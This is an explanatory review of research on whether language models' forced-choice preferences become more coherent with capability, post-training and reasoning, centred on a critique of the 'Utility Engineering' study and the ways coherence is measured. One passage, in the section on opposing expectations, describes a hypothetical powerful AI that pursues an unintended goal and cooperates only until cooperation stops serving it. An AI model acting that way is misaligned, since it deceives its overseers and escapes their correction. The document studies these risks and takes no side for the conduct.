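# Do language models' preferences become more coherent with scale, post-training and reasoning?

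## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often study a model's preferences with a forced choice, a prompt that offers two options and allows only "A" or "B" as the answer. For example, a prompt might ask whether the model would prefer "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) included both in its list of 500 outcomes, and reported that more capable models made choices that were more consistent with one another.

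Researchers learn little from one answer to such a question, so they collect thousands and check whether the answers look like the choices of one agent with one ranking of outcomes. The degree to which they do is the model's preference coherence. A list of 500 outcomes yields 124,750 pairs. If a model gave one firm answer to each pair, its answers could form roughly $10^{37{,}553}$ patterns. Only about $10^{1{,}134}$ of these would match a ranking, one for each way of ordering the 500 outcomes, so random answers would practically never produce one.

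Here, a model "prefers" the fall in poverty to the kayak if it picks the fall in poverty most of the time when researchers repeat the question. This doesn't show whether the model has feelings or desires. Economists would call this kind of preference a stated preference, because the model only answers a question about the kayak and never has to do anything to get one.

### Preference, completeness and transitivity

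The conditions that the studies test come from decision theory, which is about how an agent's choices, beliefs and values ought to fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from a single relation, "at least as preferable as". An agent strictly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B but not B at least as high as A. It is indifferent if it ranks each at least as high as the other, as most people would be between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills.

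Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent, holding the two exactly equally good. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley and a co-author who posts as Dan H give an example of a third possibility. Someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar bill to the egg would make them prefer the egg with the dollar. But quite possibly they would still prefer neither. In that case they have a preferential gap, and completeness fails.

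Completeness is difficult to test in language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a preference is nothing more than a choice, completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. The same is true of a model that may only answer "A" or "B". Studies therefore often approximate completeness by how decisive a model is, meaning how far its repeated answers depart from an even split. This approximation is loose, because a model that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars satisfies completeness even though its answers split evenly. Only the test with the extra dollar would distinguish its indifference from a gap in its preferences.

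Transitivity is easier to check. If a model picks a furnished apartment in New York over a horse, and the horse over a kayak, it should pick the apartment over the kayak. If it picks the kayak instead, its choices form a cycle. Three outcomes make three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of firm answers, of which six match a ranking and two are cycles.

Some people don't accept that a cycle is a mistake. Suppose someone compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, because those features stand out in each pair. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others see no reason why such comparisons should form a consistent ranking. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option can't depend on what it is compared with. If the comparison does change the option, the description should include that change.

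Forced-choice studies follow Broome's approach in practice, since they treat "You receive a kayak" as the same outcome in every question where it appears. Without some rule about which outcomes are the same, no model could fail a test of coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates that history above all others. Researchers therefore have to fix beforehand what counts as the same outcome, and two who fix it differently may reach different verdicts on the same answers.

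### What a utility function adds

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first has the higher number. According to the basic representation theorem, a utility function can describe an agent's preferences over a finite list of outcomes if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive.

Complete and transitive preferences put the outcomes in an order, with ties allowed and no loops or gaps. Giving higher numbers to more preferred outcomes, and equal numbers to tied ones, produces a utility function. Conversely, preferences with a cycle have no utility function, because each outcome in the cycle would need a higher number than itself. Preferences that leave two outcomes unranked have none either, because any two numbers can be compared.

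These numbers record only the order of the outcomes, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 900 describe the same ranking. This makes their averages meaningless. If one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order, but the second pair now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

Decision theorists measure how much better one outcome is than another by using lotteries, which are options that yield one prize or another with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three holidays. You like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a value of 0 and Cardiff has a value of 1, Bangkok's value is the chance of Cardiff that would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good to you as Bangkok. If that chance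 is 3/4, Bangkok's value is 0.75.

The step from the lottery to the number 0.75 assumes that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes. For a lottery $L$ that yields outcome $o_i$ with probability $p_i$,

$$U(L)=\sum_i p_i\,U(o_i).$$

An agent has expected-utility consistency if its choices obey this equation. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and receiving 100 dollars has utility 1, a gamble with an even chance of each should have utility 0.5. A model whose choices imply a utility of 0.3 for that gamble violates the equation, even if its ranking of all the options, including gambles, contains no cycle.

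John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if you rank B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that a part shared by two lotteries should make no difference to the choice between them.

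Independence is the condition that people are best known for breaking. Maurice Allais devised the standard case in the 1950s. In one version, a ticket is drawn from 100. Many people prefer a certain 2,400 dollars to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay 2,500, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. When the choice is instead between 33 tickets that pay 2,500 and 34 that pay 2,400, with nothing on the rest, many of the same people choose the 2,500. The two choices differ only in the payoff on 66 of the tickets, and within each choice that payoff is the same for both options. People who choose this way often stand by it on reflection. A model that fails a test of expected-utility consistency may therefore be doing something that many careful people do. That is harder to say of a model that prefers the kayak to the apartment, the apartment to the horse and the horse to the kayak.

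Both theorems require their conditions to hold exactly, so a single cycle rules out a utility function. Because models can answer the same question differently at different times, researchers measure how close they come to meeting the conditions. The theorems also don't restrict what an agent values, so two models can be equally coherent with opposite rankings. A good fit shows that a model chooses as if it had a utility function, but not that one exists inside the network.

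### The kinds of model and the three versions of the claim

A language model goes through several stages of training, and researchers can question it after any of them. A base model has learned only to predict text. Given the kayak question, it may answer or it may write another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests and answer as an assistant. A reasoning model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and some reasoning models have a switch that turns this off. Post-training means all training after the base stage.

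The comparisons also use model size, which is the number of parameters (the values that training sets), and a capability index, which is one number for general ability. The index may be the score on a single exam, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects, or a composite of many tests, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

"Preferences become more coherent with scale" can then mean three things. The first is that larger networks are more coherent. A clean test would compare models of different sizes from one developer, with the same training data and post-training. The second is that more capable models are more coherent, whatever makes them capable. To test this, a researcher would collect models from many developers and plot their coherence against an index of capability. The third is that later stages of training make a model more coherent,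 which a researcher would test by comparing a base model with the instruction-tuned or reasoning model trained from it.

The three quantities tend to rise together, so people easily confuse these claims, but one quantity can change without the others. A newer small model may outscore an older large one. Instruction tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, and turning reasoning on or off can change a model's exam score without changing the network. Mazeika and colleagues use "scale", "size" and "capability" more or less interchangeably, and their main plots have MMLU accuracy on the horizontal axis. Their evidence is therefore about capability, and it bears on size only to the extent that size and exam scores are correlated in the models they chose.

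Later studies distinguish more carefully between versions of the claim. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tests the capability version and repeats each correlation with six more indices, in case a trend depends on the choice of exam. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tries to separate the effects of scale and reasoning across 16 model configurations, with a base model as the baseline.

The versions of the claim lead to different predictions. If size makes preferences more coherent, larger models should be more coherent whatever their developers do after pretraining. If post-training is the cause, coherence is partly a design decision, and a different training recipe could undo it.

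### Two opposed expectations

Well before anyone tested language models' preferences, AI safety researchers had an argument for expecting coherence to rise. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) presents it with an example about pizza. Someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. Holding a mushroom slice, they pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then accept a free swap to onion, and another back to mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less. Decision theorists call such a person a money pump, and the course of action a dominated strategy, because keeping the original slice would have been better by the person's own standards.

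The argument generalises from cases like this in three steps. First, an agent that does not choose as if it were maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Second, sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems will look like expected-utility maximisers. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that a machine much more capable than us may still look coherent to us because we would be unable to spot when its choices were circular.

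Thornley and Dan H dispute the first step, finding that none of the theorems cited for it establishes what the argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, is not about dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are, but they rest on assumptions that might be false, and those assumptions look weakest in the argument for completeness.

The person with the egg and the album might have no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the extra dollar. They could then turn down the egg plus a dollar for a later choice between the plain egg and the album, and end up taking the plain egg, which is a dominated strategy. They can avoid this without completing their preferences by never taking something worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this rule they would take the album, which they don't mind. The rule also protects them against every other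 money pump of this kind, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades on offer. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has also built money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity, but those assume completeness.

The objection removes the proof, so the prediction is now only a guess, though advanced systems may well become coherent for other reasons. The argument also doesn't apply directly to the forced-choice studies, because a model that gives circular answers to three hypothetical questions loses no money. Any pressure that makes a trader consistent would affect those answers only if habits from other training carried over to them. Even a coherent system might not pursue goals in any ordinary sense, which AI Impacts treats as a separate question.

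Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, instead expects systems to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He argues that acting only to maximise one utility function is an extremely strong constraint, which should get harder to meet as a system grows more intelligent and so more complex. His main example is humans, who are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet have goals that shift from year to year and often undermine their own plans. He adds that when language models misbehave, the cause is almost never a clear rival goal, and the behaviour often changes with small details of the prompt or the random seed. He calls this view the hot mess theory of intelligence, and colleagues' judgements in an informal survey agreed with it.

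He suggests that a system's effectiveness is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently, so a system can become more effective while becoming less coherent, if its capability grows enough. He also allows that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make it more consistent.

The two camps sometimes mean different things by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein uses it to describe how a system behaves over time as it pursues a goal, whereas a forced choice tests only how the system ranks outcomes when asked. A model could rank 500 outcomes without a cycle and still drift from its goal partway through a long task, in which case both camps' expectations would be partly right.

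The kind of failure to prepare for depends on the answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) contrasts systematic pursuit of goals that nobody intended with incoherent behavior, or a "hot mess". A powerful system with one consistent wrong goal might cooperate until cooperation stopped serving that goal. Incoherent systems would cause trouble more like industrial accidents, and people would see it coming at every stage of development. Sohl-Dickstein said in 2023 that he would consider it a warning sign if intelligence and coherence started to increase together.

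## How to turn a model's answers into a coherence score

To test either expectation, researchers need to measure how coherent each model's choices are. Mazeika and colleagues collected thousands of forced choices, turned them into probabilities, fitted a utility function, and used its accuracy in predicting choices left out of the fit as the coherence score. Several later studies copied some or all of these steps.

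### Collecting the answers

The researcher first chooses the outcomes. The 500 in *Utility Engineering* include receiving 10 dollars, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and an asteroid impact that devastates Earth. Almost any sensible ranking puts the asteroid near the bottom, so a list full of such outcomes would make every model look coherent. Lists with a known correct order provide a useful comparison. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had models compare US cities by population and isotopes by half-life, as well as jokes and moral dilemmas.

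The standard prompt, from Mazeika and colleagues, introduces the two options as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. Some replies are neither "A" nor "B". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measures the probability that a reply is one of the offered options and calls this completeness. A model that picks "A" or "B" at random would get a perfect completeness score without having a ranking. Researchers who discard other replies should report how many there were, because if a model refuses the hard questions, only the easy ones are left to score.

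Many models also have a position bias, a tendency to choose the first or the second option regardless of its content. The usual remedy is to ask each question in both orders and pool the answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, so it chose the money once and the car once. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both when it was $1,000. They conclude that models express indifference by giving the same letter in both orders when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. In support, they found that pooling the two orders improved the fit of utility functions for a wide range of models.

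A pooled split of 50/50 would look the same, though, if the model ignored the options. For GPT-4o, only the neighbouring questions about 10,000 and 1,000 dollars rule this out. *AI Revealed Preferences* randomises the order in each trial and counts any cycle that position bias produces, on the grounds that the choices are incoherent whatever the cause. Chawla and colleagues do more to separate preferences from the effects of presentation, varying the wording of the question and the labels on the options as well as the order.

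The researcher then repeats each question, because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Mazeika and colleagues ran most prompts ten times at temperature 1. Suppose a model picks the apartment over the horse in nine of ten answers when the apartment comes first, and in seven of ten when it comes second. That makes 16 of 20 answers, so the estimated probability of picking the apartment is 0.8.

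Anyone who can run the network can skip the repetition and read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from its output. Buchanan and Foster do this for models whose parameters are public. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of ways to implant beliefs in a model, also does this. The shortcut doesn't work for a model that reasons first, because the probability of "A" then depends on the reasoning it wrote on that run.

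Finally, the researcher has to decide which pairs to ask about. Asking about all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, 20 times each, would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Asking about every pair is practical with a shorter list. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for example, covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten answers for each pair.

Mazeika and colleagues instead choose pairs adaptively. They start with random pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit a utility function to the answers. They then ask about new pairs whose outcomes have similar fitted utilities and have appeared in few comparisons, and fit again. For the same number of questions, this gave them a more accurate utility function than random pairs.

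### Fitting a utility model

The answers almost never match one ranking perfectly, so researchers use a utility model that allows for noise. In a Thurstonian model, each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Its utility in any single answer is a random draw from a bell curve with that average and variance, and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. If the draws are independent, the probability of picking $x$ over $y$ is

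$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose $x$ has an average utility of 1.0, $y$ has an average of 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.32. The averages differ by 0.8. The denominator is $\sqrt{0.64}$, which is also 0.8, so the probability is $\Phi(1)=0.84$.

Fitting the model means adjusting the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed ones. Doubling every average and every standard deviation doesn't change the probabilities, so the researcher has to fix the scale by convention.

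The Bradley–Terry model is the main alternative. It gives each outcome a single score $\theta$, with no variance of its own:

$$P(x \succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_x-\theta_y)}}.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1.67 between two scores gives the same 0.84. The two models' curves have nearly the same shape, so a Thurstonian model with equal variances, like the one in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, behaves much like Bradley–Terry. Separate variances matter when a language model's choices are erratic for some outcomes and consistent for others, perhaps because some descriptions are vague.

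Researchers also add terms for known quirks in how language models answer. The Bradley–Terry model in *AI Revealed Preferences* has an extra parameter for position bias, to estimate preferences with that bias removed. Chawla and colleagues add a chance that the language model picks at random. If it does so in a fifth of its answers, its probability of choosing either outcome can't exceed 0.9, however strongly it prefers one.

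Buchanan and Foster show that the way a language model picks a token already has this mathematical form. The network gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the odds of "A" against "B" depend only on the gap between their logits divided by the temperature. But the logits belong to the labels in one particular prompt, and nothing in the network's design makes the kayak score the same against a horse as against an apartment, so this form alone doesn't show that the model has a utility function. Coherence tests measure how close an option's scores are to being the same across such comparisons.

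A Thurstonian model of 500 outcomes has about 1,000 parameters, so a close fit to the answers it was fitted on is weak evidence of coherence. Researchers therefore fit the model to some of the pairs and test how well it predicts the answers to the rest. All the answers to one pair should stay on the same side of this split, as they do in *Incoherent Values?*, because otherwise the model could be tested on pairs it was also fitted to.

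### What each score measures and misses

Decisiveness is the average distance of the probabilities from an even split. Over $n$ pairs,

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\left|P(x\succ y)-0.5\right|.$$

A pair with a probability of 0.8 contributes 0.3 to decisiveness, and the highest possible score is 0.5. If the researcher uses the observed probabilities, decisiveness doesn't depend on whether the choices are consistent with each other. A model that always picks the kayak over the apartment, the apartment over the horse and the horse over the kayak gets the full 0.5. *AI Revealed Preferences* uses fitted probabilities, which give the same three answers a decisiveness of 0. The best Bradley–Terry fit to a perfect cycle gives all three outcomes equal scores, so the fitted probability for each pair is 0.5.

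Cycle probability is the chance that a model chooses three randomly drawn options in a circle. If the researcher takes one independent answer for each pair of A, B and C, and $p_{AB}$ is the probability of A over B, the chance of a cycle is

$$p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,(1-p_{AC})+(1-p_{AB})(1-p_{BC})\,p_{AC}.$$

The two terms are the probabilities of a cycle in each direction. For a model that answers at random, each term is one in eight, so the baseline cycle probability is one in four. A low cycle probability shows that the answers follow some ranking, but the ranking may have nothing to do with the outcomes. For example, a model that always picked the option with fewer letters would never produce a cycle, unless options tied in length. The cycle probability can also fall simply because a model answers more decisively.

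Utility-model fit is the share of held-out choices that the fitted utility function predicts correctly. Studies usually round first, so a prediction counts as correct if the predicted and observed probabilities fall on the same side of 0.5. Rounding discards the strength of the preference, since an observed 0.51 is treated the same as an observed 0.99. It also penalises indifference, because when a model is evenly split between two outcomes, the majority in ten answers is random and no utility function can predict it. A model with many exact ties could therefore have perfectly coherent preferences and a mediocre fit.

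Expected-utility error compares the utility of a lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The researcher adds lotteries to the list of outcomes, asks about them in the same way, and reads their utilities off the fitted model. A lottery with an even chance of two outcomes worth 1.0 and −0.6 should be worth

$$0.5\times 1.0+0.5\times(-0.6)=0.2.$$

If the model's choices imply 0.5, the error is 0.3. The model's score is the average size of this error over all the lotteries.

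This score is awkward to interpret for two reasons. It depends on the scale of the utilities, so halving every utility halves the error, and a model indifferent between all outcomes would have no error. It also assumes that the utilities inferred from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another are the right ones to average when calculating expected utility. A model could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions with different utilities that give the same ranking, and it would still have an error under this test.

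Testing strict monotonicity requires specially written outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. It called each set of seven, including the original, a ladder. An invented example of three steps on a ladder is a treatment that eases a disease's symptoms, one that stops the disease getting worse, and one that cures it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked whether the order was clear, and 100 of 146 ladders passed.

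The model under test then chooses between each version and a fixed comparison statement. As the versions improve, it should never choose them less often:

$$p_1\le p_2\le\cdots\le p_7.$$

Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass. If the fifth were 0.48, the whole series would fail because the fifth rate would be lower than the fourth. Comparing each of the 100 ladders with 30 statements gives 3,000 such series per model. The model's score is the share that pass.

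One stray answer in 20 can make a series fail the test for monotonicity, but a series that never changes passes. If a model always answers "A", pooling the two orders gives a win rate of 0.5 for all seven versions, which counts as monotonic. The researchers therefore also report looser scores. One measures how closely the win rates match the nearest series that never falls. Another is a statistical test for any upward trend, which a flat series would fail. They also check whether a version's place on the ladder helps predict held-out choices.

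### Transitivity when answers vary

Transitivity was originally defined for firm preferences, but a model may pick A over B only 70% of the time. Stochastic transitivity extends the idea to probabilities. If a model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time too. Under the same condition, strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability of picking A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities.

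Take a model with these probabilities:

$$P(A\succ B)=0.9,\quad P(B\succ C)=0.8,\quad P(A\succ C)=0.7.$$

It passes the weak test, because 0.7 is above 0.5. It fails the strong test, which would require at least 0.9. Chawla and colleagues record the shortfall, here 0.2, and average it over many triads. If the researcher takes the majority choice for each pair, there is no cycle, because A beats both and B beats C. With single sampled answers, however, the cycle probability is

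$$0.9\times0.8\times0.3+0.1\times0.2\times0.7=0.23,$$

which is almost as high as for random answers.

These three probabilities also show a weakness in utility-model fit. A utility function that ranks A first, B second and C third predicts all three majority choices, so its accuracy is 100%. Yet no Thurstonian model could produce these probabilities. In these models, the gap between the average utilities of A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, while the noise in comparing A with C is never more than the noise in the other two comparisons combined. The probability of A over C therefore can't be below 0.8, the smaller of the other two probabilities.

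Answers generated by a noisy utility function can fail the strong test, so a failure isn't always evidence against one. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models pass it, but they assume noise with the same distribution for every outcome. A Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome, as in *Utility Engineering*, can fail. In the earlier example, $x$ and $y$ had averages of 1.0 and 0.2, and the probability of $x$ over $y$ was 0.84. If a third outcome $z$ has an average of 0 and a large variance of 3.68, the probability of $y$ over $z$ is $\Phi(0.1)=0.54$ and that of $x$ over $z$ is $\Phi(0.5)=0.69$, below the 0.84 that the strong test requires.

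The same caution applies to strict monotonicity. Suppose a model prefers the fifth version on a ladder to the fourth, but chooses the fifth less often than the fourth when each is paired with the same comparison statement. Its choices among those three options violate strong stochastic transitivity. A model with a consistent ranking could fail this way if its choices are noisier in some comparisons than in others.

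Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may also produce cycles by answering from several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each. It will pick A over B in two answers out of three, and likewise B over C and C over A. The majority choices form a cycle even though none of the rankings contains one, which voting theorists call Condorcet's paradox. The cycle probability for independent answers is then one in three, higher than for random answers.

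### Why two studies' scores are hard to compare

Studies that use the same names for their scores often differ in almost everything else.

| Study | Items | Pairs asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 outcomes | Subset, chosen adaptively | 10 per prompt, both orders, temperature 1 |
| *AI Revealed Preferences* | 200 questions (one of its experiments) | 900 fixed pairs | Random order, temperature 1 |
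| *Incoherent Values?* | 100 ladders of 7, against 30 statements each | 21,000 fixed pairs | 10 in each order, temperature 0 |
| *How AI Systems Think About Education* | 144 scenarios | All 10,296 | 10 per pair |
| Chawla and colleagues | 50 per task | All 1,225 per task | Repeated in four wordings and both orders |

The items determine how hard the test is. Ten outcomes ranging from a free kayak to the end of the world are easier to rank consistently than ten kinds of office work, so the same model can score well on one list and badly on another.

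Lowering the temperature raises decisiveness because it pushes the choice probabilities toward 0 or 1. Suppose the logit for "A" is higher than the logit for "B" by 1. The model picks "A" over "B" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and always at temperature 0. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the average utilities they fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. This suggests that the ranking of outcomes is stable across temperatures, but it doesn't show that decisiveness or cycle probability would stay the same.

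The number of samples matters because a few random answers rarely split evenly. A model that is indifferent and answers every question at random has a true decisiveness of 0, but its measured decisiveness would average 0.04 with 100 answers per pair, 0.12 with ten, and 0.5, the maximum, with one. Fitting a utility model smooths out part of this error, so scores based on fitted and observed probabilities differ here too.

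Cycle counts depend on whether the researcher uses hard or soft votes. A hard vote replaces each probability with the majority choice, and a soft vote keeps the probability. The triad with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has a cycle probability of 0 with hard votes and 0.23 with soft ones. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses soft votes, while *AI Revealed Preferences* counts cycles among observed choices. In the February 2025 version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues describe cycles "in sampled preferences", which suggests soft votes, but they don't give the formula.

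An adaptive procedure deliberately asks mostly about pairs with similar utilities, so a model looks more hesitant, and its held-out choices less predictable, than if the researcher had drawn pairs at random. Suppose ten outcomes have average utilities spaced 0.4 apart, and each utility has a variance of 0.32. The model picks the better of two neighbouring outcomes 69% of the time, but almost always picks the best over the worst. One remedy is to compute decisiveness over all pairs, as in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, although the score then relies on the utility model for pairs that nobody asked about.

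## The 2025 study that reported coherence rising with capability

Later papers on this question repeat, extend or dispute *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, posted it in February 2025 and presented a revised version that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They found that models with higher MMLU scores made choices more like those of an agent with a utility function.

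### The models and the questions

All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Five are proprietary: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 2. The rest are open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They come from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute's OLMo families.

It isn't clear how many open models the study used. The main text says 18 and the appendix lists 28, and Mazeika and colleagues left both numbers in the conference version. One plot comparing the models' utilities includes 21 models, 18 of them open. The other ten in the appendix are the seven Qwen1.5 models, the largest Llama 2 and the two OLMo models. The main text's 18 are probably the ones in this plot, but readers can't be sure which models were used for each correlation.

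Each model compared pairs drawn from the same 500 outcomes and answered 20 times per pair. (*Incoherent Values?* counts 510 outcomes in the dataset, in 30 categories that range from books and jobs to legal rights for AIs.) The researchers fitted each utility function to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, or about 179,000 answers per model. Each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs.

### The trends

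The paper reports its correlations as percentages, so "75.6%" means 0.756. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against MMLU, and −1 would mean a falling one. The correlation doesn't measure how steep the line is.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU | Levels reported |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.873 | 90.3% for GPT-4o, 58.7% for coin flips |
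| Cycle probability (logarithm) | −0.787 | "below 1%" for the largest models |
| Utility-model fit | 0.756 | 92.0% for GPT-4o, 50.3% for coin flips |
| Error on explicit lotteries | −0.874 | |
| Error on implicit lotteries | −0.676 | |
| Error in valuing means to an end | −0.556 | |
| Free-text choices of the highest-utility option | 0.873 | above 60% for the largest models |

The coin flips are a simulated model that answers "A" or "B" at random, which Mazeika and colleagues added for the conference version.

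Mazeika and colleagues measure decisiveness by average confidence, the share of answers that go to whichever option the model picked more often. GPT-4o's 90.3% corresponds to a decisiveness of about 0.40. The coin-flipping model scores 58.7% rather than 50% because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly. They interpret the rise in confidence as emerging completeness, but concede that confident choices could still be randomly arranged, so they also count cycles.

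The reported cycle probabilities are hard to reconcile. According to the text, the probability is below 1% for the largest models, but the value for GPT-4o is $10^{-1.61}$, or about 2.5%, and GPT-4o has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models in the plot mentioned above. Another model may have scored below 1%, but the text doesn't name one. The value for the coin-flipping model is $10^{-0.484}$, or 33%, although random answers should form a cycle only a quarter of the time. Unless the sample of triads was small, the researchers must have used a different formula from the usual one. Both versions of the paper refer to an appendix for the method, but the appendix doesn't describe it in either version. The downward trend is therefore safer to cite than any particular level.

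The result for utility-model fit is better documented. Mazeika and colleagues state in the conference version that they always tested the fit on held-out, randomly drawn pairs. Asking mostly about close pairs, as they did, therefore shouldn't have lowered this score, though it may have lowered average confidence.

Mazeika and colleagues tested expected-utility consistency with two kinds of lottery. An explicit lottery states its probabilities, as in "50% chance of \$100, 50% chance of \$0". An implicit lottery leaves the model to judge the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average of the utilities of the individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller errors on both kinds, though the trend was less regular for implicit lotteries. The researchers conclude that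 the models do more than multiply the probabilities they are given.

The plotted errors for explicit lotteries range from roughly 0.3 to 1.0, and utilities span about −3 to 3, so even the best models are some way from exact consistency. For implicit lotteries, the paper doesn't explain where the candidates' chances come from. If the researchers supplied them, a model with different expectations about the election would show an error even if its preferences were perfectly consistent.

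The next test was whether models value some things as means to others. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. In one of them, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, his chance of promotion is 20%. Suppose promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth 0. A model that values hard work only for its results should then give it

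$$0.7\times1+0.3\times0=0.7,$$

and give not working for the promotion 0.2. For each scenario, the researchers looked for the end-state values that came closest to explaining all four of the model's utilities, and took the remaining mismatch as the error. The error fell as MMLU scores rose, though this is the weakest of the correlations.

As a control, the study used unrealistic probabilities, under which hard work made promotion less likely. The errors were much higher and no longer fell as MMLU scores rose (the correlation was 0.134). This rules out the possibility that any set of probabilities would have fitted. But a model that had only learned that people approve of hard work would produce much the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that the models work out consequences.

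All of these tests rely on choices between two labelled options, but the last one also used open questions. For example, the researchers asked which one painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, then checked whether it named the painting with the highest utility in its forced choices. The largest models did this for more than 60% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B for 36.6%. So a model's forced choices give some information about what it says in its own words, though even the largest models may have named something else in up to 40% of their answers.

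### Looking for utilities inside the network

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They gave a model the description of one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe to predict that outcome's average utility and variance from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. They then tested how well the probe's predictions accounted for the model's choices.

The main comparison covers three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. For small models, the probes did little better than chance. For the largest, they did nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This suggests that the larger network contains information about how it will rank an outcome before it processes the alternative. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use when it chooses. The comparison is also uneven, because there is little for a probe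 to find if the small model's choices follow no clear ranking.

The researchers also report that utilities became more alike across models. For each model, they measured the spread between its utilities and those of the four models closest to it in MMLU score. This spread had a correlation of −0.976 with MMLU score. The correlation is so strong partly because neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths the curve. The trend in fit would also produce some convergence by itself, because two noisy estimates of the same ranking agree less than two precise ones. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the shared ranking comes from overlapping training data.

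### What the choice of models leaves open

Mazeika and colleagues mostly use "scale" to mean MMLU score, which doesn't always rise with size, even among the models they tested. Llama 2 13B scores lower on MMLU than the much smaller Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. If its choices are also less coherent than theirs, that supports the claim that coherence rises with capability and counts against the claim that it rises with size. They could have tested the effect of size better with their seven Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but they don't report a trend within that family. The closest they get is comparing probes in three Llama models, each from a different release.

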